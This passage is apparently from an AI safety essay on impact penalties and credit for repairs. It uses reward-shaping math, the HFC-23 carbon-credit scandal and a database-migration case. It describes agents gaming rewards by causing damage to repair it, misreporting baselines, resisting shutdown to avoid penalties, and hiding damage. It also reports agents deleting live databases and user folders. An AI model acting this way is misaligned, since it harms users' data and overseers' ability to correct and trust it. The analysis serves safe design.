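With a refunded charge, the agent pays when the deviation rises and gets the money back when it falls. The charge at each step is $\beta(d_t - d_{t-1})$, so the total is

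$$\beta\left[(d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1})\right] = \beta\,(d_T - d_0)$$

Each $d$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. The deviation is zero at the start, so the total depends only on the final state. Repeated damage and repair therefore earn the agent nothing overall, provided that every refund equals the charge.

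With a running charge of 1 point an hour and a refunded charge of 8 points, the robot pays:

| What the robot does | Running charge | Refunded charge |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the exit for the first hour, then clears it | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks it for seven hours, then clears it | 7 | 0 |
| Blocks it for all eight hours and leaves it blocked | 8 | 8 |
| Blocks it in the last hour and leaves it blocked | 1 | 8 |

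Because the charge is refunded, the robot loses no points overall for leaving the fire exit blocked for seven hours. Raising the charge to 800 points wouldn't help, because the robot would get all 800 back. If a fire starts in the third hour, the people inside can't use the exit, even if the robot planned to clear it in the eighth.

The running charge has the opposite weakness. If clearing the pallets takes 2 points of effort, the robot clears them only when this saves more than two hours of charges, so in the last two hours it scores higher by leaving the exit blocked for the night shift. With the refunded charge, clearing the exit is worth 8 points at any time before the end.

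A refunded charge suits changes that do no harm while they last. A cleaning robot has to move the chairs to mop under them, and nobody minds as long as the chairs are back by morning. A running charge would push the robot to rush the mopping. A designer can use a running charge for blocked fire exits and a refunded one for moved chairs, but this requires knowing in advance which temporary changes are harmful.

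The penalty per step also doesn't have to be constant. An ecologist can reasonably assume that two years without a marsh are about twice as bad as one. But if an agent makes a private folder public, most of the harm may come in the first minute, when a stranger's program copies it. A constant hourly penalty would be far too low for that minute.

Neither charge works if the deviation measure ignores changes that the agent can still reverse, as undiscounted reachability does. Such a measure shows no deviation when an exit is blocked by pallets that the agent can still move.

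### What discounting changes

Agents usually discount future rewards and penalties by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, built this into a refunded charge and proved that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. They also found that it prevented side effects in small simulated worlds while the agents still completed their tasks. As Naiff and Goel set out the formula, the charge at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, and the discounted total is

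$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

The middle terms cancel again, but the final deviation now counts for less the longer the task lasts. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, permanent damage incurs 37% of the full penalty in a task of 100 steps and less than 1% in a task of 500.

The formula gradually reverses the agent's charge even if the agent repairs nothing. When the agent breaks a vase, the charge is 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. On each later step with the vase still broken, the charge is 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, which slightly reduces the total. If the task never ends, the discounted reductions add up to exactly the original charge, leaving no net charge for breaking the vase. This formula is therefore suitable only for short tasks with a definite end.

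Leaving $\gamma$ out of the charge itself avoids the problem. The agent then pays 1 point when it breaks the vase and gets 1 point back when it mends it, but discounting makes the later point worth less. If the repair comes *n* steps after the damage, the net cost at the moment of damage is

$$1 - \gamma^n$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, damage that lasts ten steps incurs about 10% of the full penalty, damage that lasts 100 steps incurs 63%, and permanent damage incurs all of it. Delay now increases the penalty, but the designer has little control over how much, because designers normally choose $\gamma$ for other reasons, such as how far ahead the agent should plan.

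### Repairs that never finish

A running charge stops when the task ends, even if the damage is still there, as in the last row of the warehouse table. If the robot can end its own shift, it has a reason to do so as soon as it has blocked the exit and collected its reward.

The designer can correct this by charging at the end for the harm still to come. If the next inspection is ten hours after the shift, a blocked exit costs the robot another 10 points. Krakovna and colleagues used a similar correction in their 2020 proposal, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. They gave every ordinary step a weight of $1-\gamma$ and the final step a weight of 1. The weights fit together because

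$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 1$$

A final state with a weight of 1 counts as much as if it lasted forever, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. With these weights, a running charge has the same total as the refunded charge without $\gamma$, up to a constant factor. Both add a small penalty for each step of delay and the full penalty for damage that remains.

The owner may also switch the agent off before it finishes a repair. Suppose the robot plans to block the exit for seven hours, with a 2% chance of being switched off each hour. The chance of a shutdown before it clears the exit is about 13%, so its expected penalty under the refunded charge is 8 × 0.13, or about 1 point. Random shutdowns during training would therefore make an agent more reluctant to do damage that it intends to repair later.

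The agent also has a reason to resist being shut down. A robot that has blocked the exit loses 8 points if someone switches it off now, but nothing if it can clear the pallets first. The charge for harm still to come has the same effect. Under a plain running charge, the robot instead gains from a shutdown because its charges stop. A designer could remove both incentives by recording, when someone else switches the agent off, the total it would have expected if it had continued. This requires a good estimate of what the agent would have done, and damage left behind by a shutdown would no longer count fully against the agent.

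The repair shouldn't depend on the agent still running. An agent that needs to open a private folder for an hour can set the access to expire, so that the folder closes even if the agent has stopped. Before making other changes, it can give a separate program the instructions for undoing them, much as a saga keeps its compensating transactions in the system. Regulators similarly require a wetland bank to put up a bond before it sells credits. The bond pays for the repair if the company goes bankrupt, but somebody still has to find a contractor, whereas the separate program can carry out the repair by itself.

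Some tasks, such as driving round a bend, are dangerous to interrupt at any point. Before starting such a task, the agent needs a safe way to stop, such as pulling over. If there is none and no one else could finish the repair, the designer should treat the damage as permanent from the moment the agent causes it, and reverse the penalty only once the repair is complete.

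## Removing the reward for causing damage in order to repair it

Refunding an agent's penalty when it repairs damage gives it a reason to make repairs. If the refund is too large, the agent also gains by causing damage and then repairing it. Chemical plants that were paid to destroy a waste gas responded to the same incentive by making more of the gas. A refund can also tempt an agent to exaggerate the damage that would have happened if it had not acted, or to take less care because damage is easy to repair. A safeguard against one of these incentives often does nothing about the others.

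### When a cycle of damage and repair pays

Suppose an agent pays a penalty *p* when it does some damage and receives a credit *c* when it repairs the damage *n* steps later. The effort of doing both costs it *e* points, and it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. One round of damage and repair leaves the agent better off whenever

$$\gamma^n c > p + e$$

For example, a designer deducts 5 points from a cleaning robot for every spill and, to encourage tidiness, gives it 8 points for every spill it mops up. Spilling and mopping takes ten steps and 1 point of effort. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the 8-point reward is worth 7.2 points at the moment of the spill, while the robot loses 6 points for the spill and the effort. It gains 1.2 points each time and can repeat this for as long as it has water.

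If the credit is no larger than the penalty, the agent never gains from the cycle, because $\gamma^n$ is at most 1 and the effort reduces its reward. Delay also reduces the gain, and with these numbers the robot gains nothing if the cycle takes 29 steps or more. A wetland takes decades to restore, so few developers could profit from draining one in order to restore it. An agent can delete and recover a file within a second, so the cycle is a greater danger in software than in ecology.

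### Rewards that an agent cannot collect by going in circles

Even simple learning programs find such cycles. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained one to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalizing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and gives a smaller example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal a few squares away. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and can keep gaining points without reaching the goal.

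The remedy is to subtract 3 points for every step back. The agent then loses a total of 2 points for a step forward and a step back, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*

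$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, the potential rises by 3 with each square towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are best. The proof compares the best total reward that the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with and without the added reward:

$$Q^*_{\text{with}}(s,a) = Q^*_{\text{without}}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

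The two differ only by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action, so the best action in each state is still the best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment.

An agent may still earn reward for single steps in a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee covers the total reward, so no policy can raise its total by looping. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, and an agent in training may follow many worse ones before finding it. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well the agents learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

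### Why a full refund needs an exception at the end

The theorem needs an extra condition for tasks that end. Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the problem with two possible endings. The better ending earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the worse one earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent receives about 110 points for the better ending and 990 for the worse, so it chooses the worse. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

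An impact penalty that the designer fully refunds on repair has the same form, with $\Phi(s) = -\beta\, d(s)$, where $d$ is the deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore can't gain reward by repeatedly causing damage and repairing it. But if the designer also sets the final potential to zero, the penalty no longer affects the agent's best policy.

Suppose there is no discounting, a shortcut through a vase saves time worth 1 point, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points. If the final potential is zero, the agent loses 5 points when it breaks the vase and gets all 5 back when the episode ends, even though the vase is still broken. It ends 1 point ahead, just as it would with no penalty. If the designer leaves the final potential at −5, the agent ends with −4, so it does better to go around the vase.

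A designer of impact penalties therefore has to break the condition that Grześ recommends, because the penalty is meant to change the best policy. Breaking it doesn't bring back the reward for cycles of damage and repair, because the total still telescopes to the first and last states. But discounting shrinks the final penalty in long tasks, so an agent that has left something broken gains by delaying the end of the task.

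The designer must also use the same measure when subtracting points for damage and returning them for repair. According to Bahrpeyma, the potential may change while the agent works, provided that each step subtracts the potential in force when the step began and adds the one in force when it ended. Suppose the designer raises the penalty for a broken vase from 5 points to 8 before the agent repairs it. Under the correct formula, the agent loses the extra 3 points when the penalty rises and regains all 8 when it repairs the vase, for a total of zero. If the designer forgets the extra deduction, the agent loses 5 points and regains 8, so it has a reason to break vases whenever it expects the penalty to rise.

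### The plants that made waste gas to destroy it

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol carbon-credit scheme, factories in developing countries earned credits by destroying the gas. Each credit stood for a ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Researcher Lambert Schneider explained in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* that destroying a single ton of such a gas earned thousands of credits.

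The scheme's rule-makers had foreseen that factories might make extra gas, so they set two limits. They capped the ratio of waste gas to refrigerant on which a plant could earn credits at 3% or the plant's lowest yearly ratio from a three-year period between 2000 and 2004, whichever was lower. They also capped the yearly amount of refrigerant that counted towards credits, based on the plant's past production.

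Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) is a campaign group's request that the scheme's board change these rules. It analyzed 163 monitoring reports from the plants and covered 19 registered projects, 17 of which had received credits. Before the scheme, the plants' waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%. Once credits were available, 11 of the 17 ran steadily at their credited ratio or just above it. Another plant began below its credited ratio and then stayed above it in every later report, perhaps because its managers had realized how much the gas was worth.

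The strongest evidence comes from two plants that had used up their yearly allowance and temporarily could not earn credits. Both ran at much lower waste ratios during those periods, one at 1.1%, and went back above their credited ratios when credits were available again. A third plant made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production and eventually shut down. It restarted on the first day of the next crediting year.

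The cycle condition explains why. The plants paid no penalty for generating the gas, so *p* was zero. Once the equipment was in place, destroying the gas cost them about 8 US cents per credit. At 10 dollars per credit, the low end of the 10 to 30 dollar range that Carbon Market Watch considered, more than 99% of the income was profit.

The sample includes only two plants without credits, and the group that collected the figures was campaigning for stricter rules. But the data came from the companies, and Schneider's journal article *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) evaluates the same kind of project. Calel (2011), in a comment with the same title, calls Schneider's evidence compelling. The figures don't prove that the scheme raised emissions overall, because the plants destroyed gas that they might otherwise have released, including some beyond the credited limit.

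According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the board suspended the crediting rule in 2010 after its expert panel confirmed major loopholes. The panel had a revised rule ready for the board's meeting at the end of May 2011. Carbon Market Watch had proposed lowering the credited ratio to 0.2%, well below what any plant had achieved. At a price of 1 dollar per credit, destroying the gas would still have been profitable, but a plant would have earned nothing by making more of it.

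Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 and another potent greenhouse gas, SF6, under a related scheme. In 2011, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. At two or more plants, production of the main product did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Ordinary business growth is therefore an unlikely explanation for the extra waste gas.

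These factories resemble a trained agent more closely than most developers do, because they could adjust the damage precisely, repair it at once and repeat the cycle every day. Yet a few of them earned less than they could have. At three plants the waste ratio moved above and below the credited level, and two plants made less refrigerant than they could have claimed for. Carbon Market Watch suggests that their managers either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to exploit it. Training doesn't give an agent that reluctance, because it reinforces whatever earns more reward.

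### Exaggerating the damage expected anyway

A company can also earn undeserved credit without doing extra damage. If the rules give credit for preventing losses, the company gains by overstating the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

Suppose a developer clears 50 hectares of forest and makes up for it by protecting forest elsewhere for 20 years. If unprotected forest shrinks by 4% a year, about 56 of every 100 hectares would disappear in that time, so protecting 90 hectares saves the required 50. If the true rate is 1%, only about 18 of every 100 hectares would disappear, and the developer would need to protect 275 to save 50. A developer who persuades the regulator that the rate is 4% when it is really 1% protects only 90 hectares, which saves about 16 and leaves about two-thirds of the loss uncompensated.

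Maron and colleagues describe this incentive, citing a 2015 article by Gordon and others on perverse incentives in offset policy. Developers gain by overstating both the general decline of nature and the risk to the particular site, since either makes the required offset smaller. Maron and colleagues also cite the article for the risk that money raised from environmental damage replaces what governments were already spending on nature. *Locking in loss* (2015), by Maron and others, examined the declining baselines in Australian offset policies. With such a baseline, a policy can at best stabilize the rate of loss, according to *Disentangling the "net" from the "offset"* (2023).

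An agent could exploit an inaction baseline in a similar way if it supplied the forecast of what would happen without it. Suppose a maintenance agent deletes a customer's database by mistake and reports that the disk was about to fail. If the designer believes the report, the database is missing from the baseline too, and the agent receives no penalty for deleting it. If the designer also rewards the agent for preventing losses, it can earn reward by predicting crashes that were never going to happen.

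The analogy is imperfect because a forecast about a forest covers decades and many owners, while a designer can often test a forecast about a disk by examining the disk. But an agent may know the system much better than anyone who checks its forecasts, as a developer often knows its site better than the regulator does.

### Taking less care because repair is available

Credit for repairs can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't plan any damage. Suppose a robot can walk round a vase, losing 1 point for the extra time, or rush past with a 20% chance of breaking the vase. The penalty for a broken vase is 10 points, and mending it takes 2 points of effort.

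Without credit for repairs, the robot loses 2 points on average by rushing, so it walks round. With a full refund, it loses only the 2 points of repair effort per accident, or 0.4 points on average, so it rushes. The robot can't gain points by breaking and repairing vases, so it never breaks one on purpose, but when it rushes it still breaks one by accident one time in five.

A partial refund can preserve both the care and the repair. If *m* is the effort of mending, *a* the cost of taking care and *q* the chance of an accident without it, the credit *c* should satisfy

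$$m < c < p + m - \frac{a}{q}$$

The credit must be above *m* for the agent to have reason to mend damage, and below the upper limit for it to have reason to take care. Here the range runs from 2 to 7 points, so a credit of 6 works, while a full refund of 10 is too much. A designer will seldom know *a* and *q* for every task, so a credit only slightly above the effort of mending is safer, because it keeps the agent careful in more situations.

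Critics of biodiversity offsets fear the same loss of care and call offsets a "licence to trash". Maron and colleagues find evidence for this in parts of Australia and North America, where offsetting damage quickly became more common than avoiding it. They also find that offsets give developers and planners more to negotiate about, so planners may consider projects they would once have rejected outright.

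Offsets also seem to make developers more careful. In work by Pascoe, Cannard and Steven (2019), people proposing developments tried out different layouts in a program that calculated what each would cost them in offsets. The plans they submitted did substantially less harm to wildlife than their first ones. Maron and colleagues also report that the prospect of paying for offsets sometimes leads developers to cancel projects early. Regulators may never hear of these cases, because developers can drop a harmful plan before formally proposing it, so the official record probably understates how much damage the rules prevent.

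Two studies, one in New South Wales and one in Florida, found no link between the introduction of offset policies and a change in the overall rate of harm. That could mean that offsets have little influence on developers, or that greater care in some projects cancels out less care in others.

The effect of an offset depends on the rule it replaced, which reconciles much of this evidence. If developers could previously destroy a habitat without paying, requiring them to pay for an offset makes destruction more expensive. The OECD has this case in mind when it argues that offsets should reduce damage. If planners would previously have refused permission, the offset lets developers pay to destroy the habitat.

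Credit for an agent's repairs resembles the second case, because the agent already faces the full penalty for damage and the credit can only reduce it. Evidence that developers avoid damage when they have to pay for offsets therefore supports penalizing damage, but not refunding the penalty after repairs.

### What the safeguards prevent

Three safeguards come up repeatedly, and each leaves something open:

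| Safeguard | Damage done for the credit | Exaggerated forecasts | Less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay more for repair than the damage cost | Prevents it, if the agent really pays for the damage | No effect | Little effect |
| Fix the baseline beforehand | No effect | Prevents most of them | No effect |
| Give no credit for avoidable damage | Prevents it | May encourage them | Prevents it |

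**Never rewarding repair more than the damage was penalized.** This rule follows from the cycle condition, but *p* has to be the penalty the agent can expect. Suppose the cleaning robot loses 5 points for a spill and earns 5 for mopping it up, but the designer notices only half of the spills and every mopping. The robot then expects to lose 2.5 points in penalties and 1 point in effort for a credit worth 4.5, so it gains a point per round. The designer can prevent this by giving credit only for repairing damage that already appears in an independent record, and only up to the amount charged, but then an agent that has done unnoticed damage has no reason to report it.

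If the safeguard had been applied strictly, the refrigerant plants would have received no credit for destroying the gas, because they were charged nothing for making it. They might then have released it. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* suggested paying plants the extra cost of destroying the gas plus a reasonable return. This would shrink the profit from more than a hundred times the running cost to a modest margin, though any profit leaves some incentive to make more gas. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to clean up damage that other people caused, for which the agent receives no penalty, can set the reward just high enough to outweigh the effort.

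**Fixing the baseline beforehand.** According to Maron and colleagues, England chose a fixed baseline for its biodiversity rules partly because its policymakers had seen the Australian policies fail. Under a fixed baseline, developers earn nothing for preventing a predicted loss, so they have no reason to exaggerate the prediction. However, an agent with a fixed starting-state baseline has a reason to interfere with other people's changes. A designer can instead use an inaction baseline, fix the forecasting model in advance, and have a separate program run it. The designer must also record the starting state before the agent can act, or the agent could make a mess first and then claim credit for returning to that mess.

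A fixed baseline does not stop an agent from doing damage up to the level the baseline allows. The credited waste ratios were fixed, and most of the plants made just enough gas to reach them.

One rule is to give an agent no credit for repairing damage it could have avoided. This covers both an agent that breaks a vase in order to mend it and one that breaks it by rushing, since either could have left the vase intact. Planners have a similar rule, which requires damage to be avoided and minimized before offsets are used, but they often fail to enforce it. According to *Disentangling the "net" from the "offset"*, 37 countries make no net loss mandatory, but only ten impose this requirement firmly and with effective guidance.

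Someone also has to decide which damage was avoidable, and the agent gains by claiming that an accident was unavoidable. This is easier to judge in simulation, where a designer can rerun the same task with a slower, more careful agent. If that agent finishes without breaking the vase, the damage was avoidable.

The rule is also hard to keep once the damage has happened. Calel shows this with a game between a company and the board that issues carbon credits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new plant would emit 100 tons, or 10 with cleaning equipment, and that the company's next-best business would emit 5. The plant is worth building only if the company can sell credits for running the equipment. The board would prefer that nobody built the plant, so it announces that it will refuse the credits. But once the plant exists, refusing them means 100 tons of emissions and granting them means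 10. The company foresees that the board will grant them, so it builds the plant, and emissions end up at 10 tons instead of 5. Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help, because a company that always builds gets its best result every time.

A designer is in a stronger position than the board because the penalty formula is fixed before training, so no one has to decide again after each accident. The owner of a working agent, however, faces the same problem as the board. If the agent carelessly deletes a file, the owner wants the file back, whether or not the agent deserves credit for recovering it.

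Calel's fallback is to use a separate fund, outside the credit market, to pay for destroying the gas. The owner can likewise order the repair as a new task and leave the penalty for the deletion in place. But if the agent earns a reward for that task, the reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or the agent will again benefit from deleting files that it expects to be asked to recover.

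## Four rules for crediting repair, compared on one case

A designer wants an agent to avoid damage and to repair any it causes. This section uses an invented case to compare how well four rules achieve both goals.

An agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. It can copy them to a test system, check them there and then switch over. This careful plan earns 8 points and does no damage. The quick plan, converting the live records directly, earns 10 points but scrambles some of them, which the designer counts as 5 points of damage. The agent can then try to repair the scrambled records, and it succeeds with probability *q*.

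Agents do damage live databases. The news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live data of a personal website. The agent ran a command that needs a scratch database it can wipe, but pointed it at the live one. The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The report's title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other copies, but not all of it.

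### What the agent earns under each rule

Under a no-credit rule, the agent loses 5 points for the damage whatever it does afterwards. The quick plan nets 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the agent chooses the careful plan. But if an unexpected fault scrambles some records anyway, the agent has already lost its 5 points, and it does better to leave the records scrambled if a repair takes any effort. Such accidents are not rare, since in *Task Success Is Not Enough* agents made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs even on clearly worded tasks that contained a trap.

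Under a full-refund rule, a successful repair returns the 5 points. The quick plan then nets an average of

$$10 - 5(1-q) = 5 + 5q$$

This is more than 8 when *q* exceeds 0.6. An agent that believes *q* is 0.9 expects 9.5 points and chooses the quick plan. If *q* is really 0.4, it averages 7 points, one less than the careful plan earns, and six in ten migrations leave the records scrambled. Training on many similar migrations would correct this mistake, because the agent would experience the failures. A language-model agent doing the task for the first time has only its own estimate of *q*.

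Those estimates can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve a coding task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the 100 tasks. Its average estimate was 77% when it reviewed the finished solutions and 99% before any attempt, which is when an agent has to choose its plan. The models are no longer current, and solving a coding task differs from repairing a database, but a gap between 0.9 and 0.4 is clearly possible.

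Real values of *q* also fall on both sides of 0.6. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made in browsers and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them, or 52%, without help. The share ranged from a third to two-thirds, depending on the model and the kind of task. Many of these errors were temporary, such as typing a city into the address bar, and lasting damage is probably harder to repair.

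Under a verified-undo rule, the agent gets the refund only if an independent check confirms an exact undo, and compensation earns nothing. Suppose *q* is 0.9 but only a third of the successful repairs are exact undos. The chance of a refund is then 0.3, and the quick plan nets 6.5 points instead of 9.5, so the agent takes care. If an exact undo is possible whenever the repair succeeds, the rule gives the same results as a full refund, including the wrong choice by an overconfident agent.

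The final rule is a construction for this comparison, not a published proposal, and no experiment has tested it. The charge of 5 points always stands, and the agent pays a surcharge of 3 more if it leaves the damage unrepaired. The quick plan nets

$$10 - 5 - 3(1-q) = 2 + 3q$$

This is never more than 5, so the agent chooses the careful plan even if it is certain it could repair everything. After an accident, a successful repair saves it 3 points.

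| Rule | Quick plan nets | Expected if the agent believes *q* is 0.9 | Average if *q* is really 0.4 | Agent's choice | Repairs accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 5 | 5 | 5 | Careful plan | No |
| Full refund | 5 + 5*q* | 9.5 | 7 | Quick plan | Yes |
| Verified undo, where every repair is exact | 5 + 5*q* | 9.5 | 7 | Quick plan | Yes |
| Verified undo, where only compensation is possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | Careful plan | No |
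| Standing charge with surcharge | 2 + 3*q* | 4.7 | 3.2 | Careful plan | Yes |

The first three columns of figures leave out the effort of repairing. Suppose each attempt takes 1 point of effort, whether or not it works. Under a full refund, the quick plan then beats the careful one only if *q* exceeds 0.8. The overconfident agent still chooses the quick plan, expecting 8.5 points, but averages 6. Under the surcharge rule, the agent attempts a repair only if 3*q* is more than 1, which means *q* must be above one-third. When *q* is 0.4, a surcharge of 3 is barely large enough to make the agent attempt a repair.

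### How the surcharge works

A charge of 5 with a surcharge of 3 is the same as a charge of 8 with 3 refunded on repair. Since the refund is smaller than the charge, the agent can't profit by repeatedly causing damage and repairing it. Keeping the original charge of 5 and refunding only 2.9 would also work here, because the quick plan would net at most 7.9, just below the careful plan's 8. But if the careful plan earned only 7, an agent that believed *q* was 0.9 would expect 7.6 from the quick plan and choose it. With the surcharge, it would expect 4.7 from the quick plan and still choose the careful one.

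A designer could build the rule from two existing baselines. A stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent 5 points when it does the damage, and later repair does not reduce that penalty. Comparing the final state with the inaction baseline then adds 3 points if the damage is still there. The stepwise part should count only losses, or it would penalize the agent again for the repair.

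Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that begins when someone breaks another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to order more medicine. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a supervising program that recommends the least serious violation when every available action breaks some rule. The surcharge has a similar purpose. Once the records are scrambled, the agent can no longer avoid a violation, but leaving them scrambled is worse than repairing them, so leaving them has to carry a larger penalty.

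American law on hazardous waste works much the same way. OpenJurist's *United States v. Parsons* quotes a provision under which a liable company that fails to clean up "without sufficient cause" may owe punitive damages of one to three times the government's resulting costs. According to ELR's *United States v. Parsons* (1991), the court ruled that these damages are added to the costs themselves, so the company can owe four times the cost of the cleanup. The parallel is closest for the surcharge. A company can also cite its reasons for not cleaning up, and an agent sometimes needs that option too.

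### Testing the surcharge on harder cases

The surcharge rule works well in the database case partly because everyone agrees on what the damage is and a repair can only help. Four variations remove those advantages. The table assumes that the agent keeps its task reward once it has finished the migration. It also assumes that the checker only compares the database with an old copy, except under the verified-undo rule.

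| Variation | No credit | Full refund | Verified undo | Standing charge with surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty treats a task effect as damage | Agent leaves it in place | Agent gains 5 by undoing it | Agent gains 5 by undoing it | Agent gains 3 by undoing it |
| An undo would erase a colleague's later edits | Agent leaves them alone | Agent gains 5 by erasing them | Agent gains nothing by erasing them | Agent gains 3 by erasing them |
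| Customers have read a mistaken email | Agent sends no correction | A correction cancels the whole charge | Agent sends no correction | A correction saves 3, and the charge of 5 stands |
| The repair is riskier than the damage | Agent leaves the damage | Agent attempts it if it thinks the risk is below 7.7% | Same as full refund, if the undo would be exact | Agent attempts it if it thinks the risk is below 4.8% |

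**A wrongly identified task effect.** Suppose the company wants the migration to merge duplicate customer records, but the designer left merging off the list of permitted changes. The penalty then treats the merged records as damage, so after finishing the careful plan, the agent can lower its penalty by 3 points by splitting the records again. This is the problem of the vase on the conveyor belt. The surcharge makes it smaller than a full refund would, but doesn't remove it. The designer can remove it by applying the surcharge only after the owner confirms that the change is damage. Until then, the agent should report the change and leave it alone.

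**A colleague's later edits.** Suppose the agent put wrong phone numbers into 200 records, and a colleague has since entered new numbers in 20 of them. Restoring the old database lets the agent avoid the surcharge but erases the colleague's work. If the designer deducts at least 5 points for the erased numbers, restoring everything leaves the agent at least 2 points worse off, so it does best to restore only the other 180 records. The surcharge rule therefore needs the same protection for later work as a verified undo.

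The verified-undo rule can be too strict about leftovers. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite and then deleted it, the database kept an empty internal table. A designer who demanded an exact match would refuse credit for that undo, although the leftover may not matter to anyone. The people who use the database should therefore decide what must match.

**An email that customers have already read.** Suppose the scrambled records caused the company to email customers the wrong account balances. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, but Waghmare and Sufi classify a message delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The surcharge rule fits both views. The agent can't recover the 5 points, because the customers have read the email, but it saves 3 points by sending a correction.

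This works only if the designer waives the surcharge for the best available remedy. If the agent had to restore the earlier situation completely, *q* would be zero and it would have no reason to send the correction. The standing charge also has to be much larger than 5 for emails whose harm a correction hardly reduces, such as one that reveals a customer's address to another customer.

Suppose the only way to repair the scrambled records has a 10% chance of wiping the whole database, which the designer counts as 60 points of damage. The owner expects to lose 6 points from that risk and gain 4.5 from the repair, so the agent should leave the records alone. It does so under all four rules if it estimates the risk correctly. If it underestimates the risk at 2%, it attempts the repair under either a full refund or the surcharge rule. The surcharge is less dangerous than the full refund only because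 the agent has less to gain by repairing.

Recovery attempts often do further harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, or about 25% after weighting the sample, the agent did something harmful as it carried on. In two-thirds of those 30 cases it repeated an effect, and in the others it did damage such as deleting a user's data or ordering the wrong product. The harm was still there at the end in all 30 cases. Some of it may have resulted from ordinary bad planning rather than the failure, and most of the confirmed cases come from a simulated shopping application.

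An AI agent's attempted repair failed in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a user reported that the agent concluded it had saved a backup in the wrong place. A misplaced backup would have done little harm, but when the agent tried to delete the copy, it deleted the user's whole profile folder instead.

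The agent therefore needs a way to hand a repair to a person. If handing it over is free, the agent will hand over every repair to save itself the effort. Suppose that handing over costs 1.5 points and cancels the surcharge, while repairing takes 1 point of effort. The agent then repairs the damage itself when

$$1 + 3(1-q) < 1.5$$

that is, when it believes *q* is above about 0.83, provided the repair can't make things worse. Any risk of further damage raises this threshold. An overconfident agent will still attempt some repairs that it should hand over, so the designer also has to block the most dangerous commands.

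The surcharge has another weakness: it gives the agent more reason to hide damage. Suppose a repair is certain to work but reveals the damage in the log. Under the surcharge, the agent loses 6 points if it repairs the damage, including the effort, and 8 if it hides the damage and someone notices. Hiding is therefore better for the agent unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. Under a full refund, the agent loses only 1 point of effort by repairing and 5 points if caught hiding, so repairing is better once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. The surcharge rule therefore depends more heavily on a log that the agent can't edit.

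### When each rule is the best choice

Giving no credit for repair is best when an attempted repair could easily make things worse, or when nobody can check whether it worked. The agent should then stop and report the damage, and a person should decide what to do. If the designer wants the agent to repair anything, the designer has to instruct it separately.

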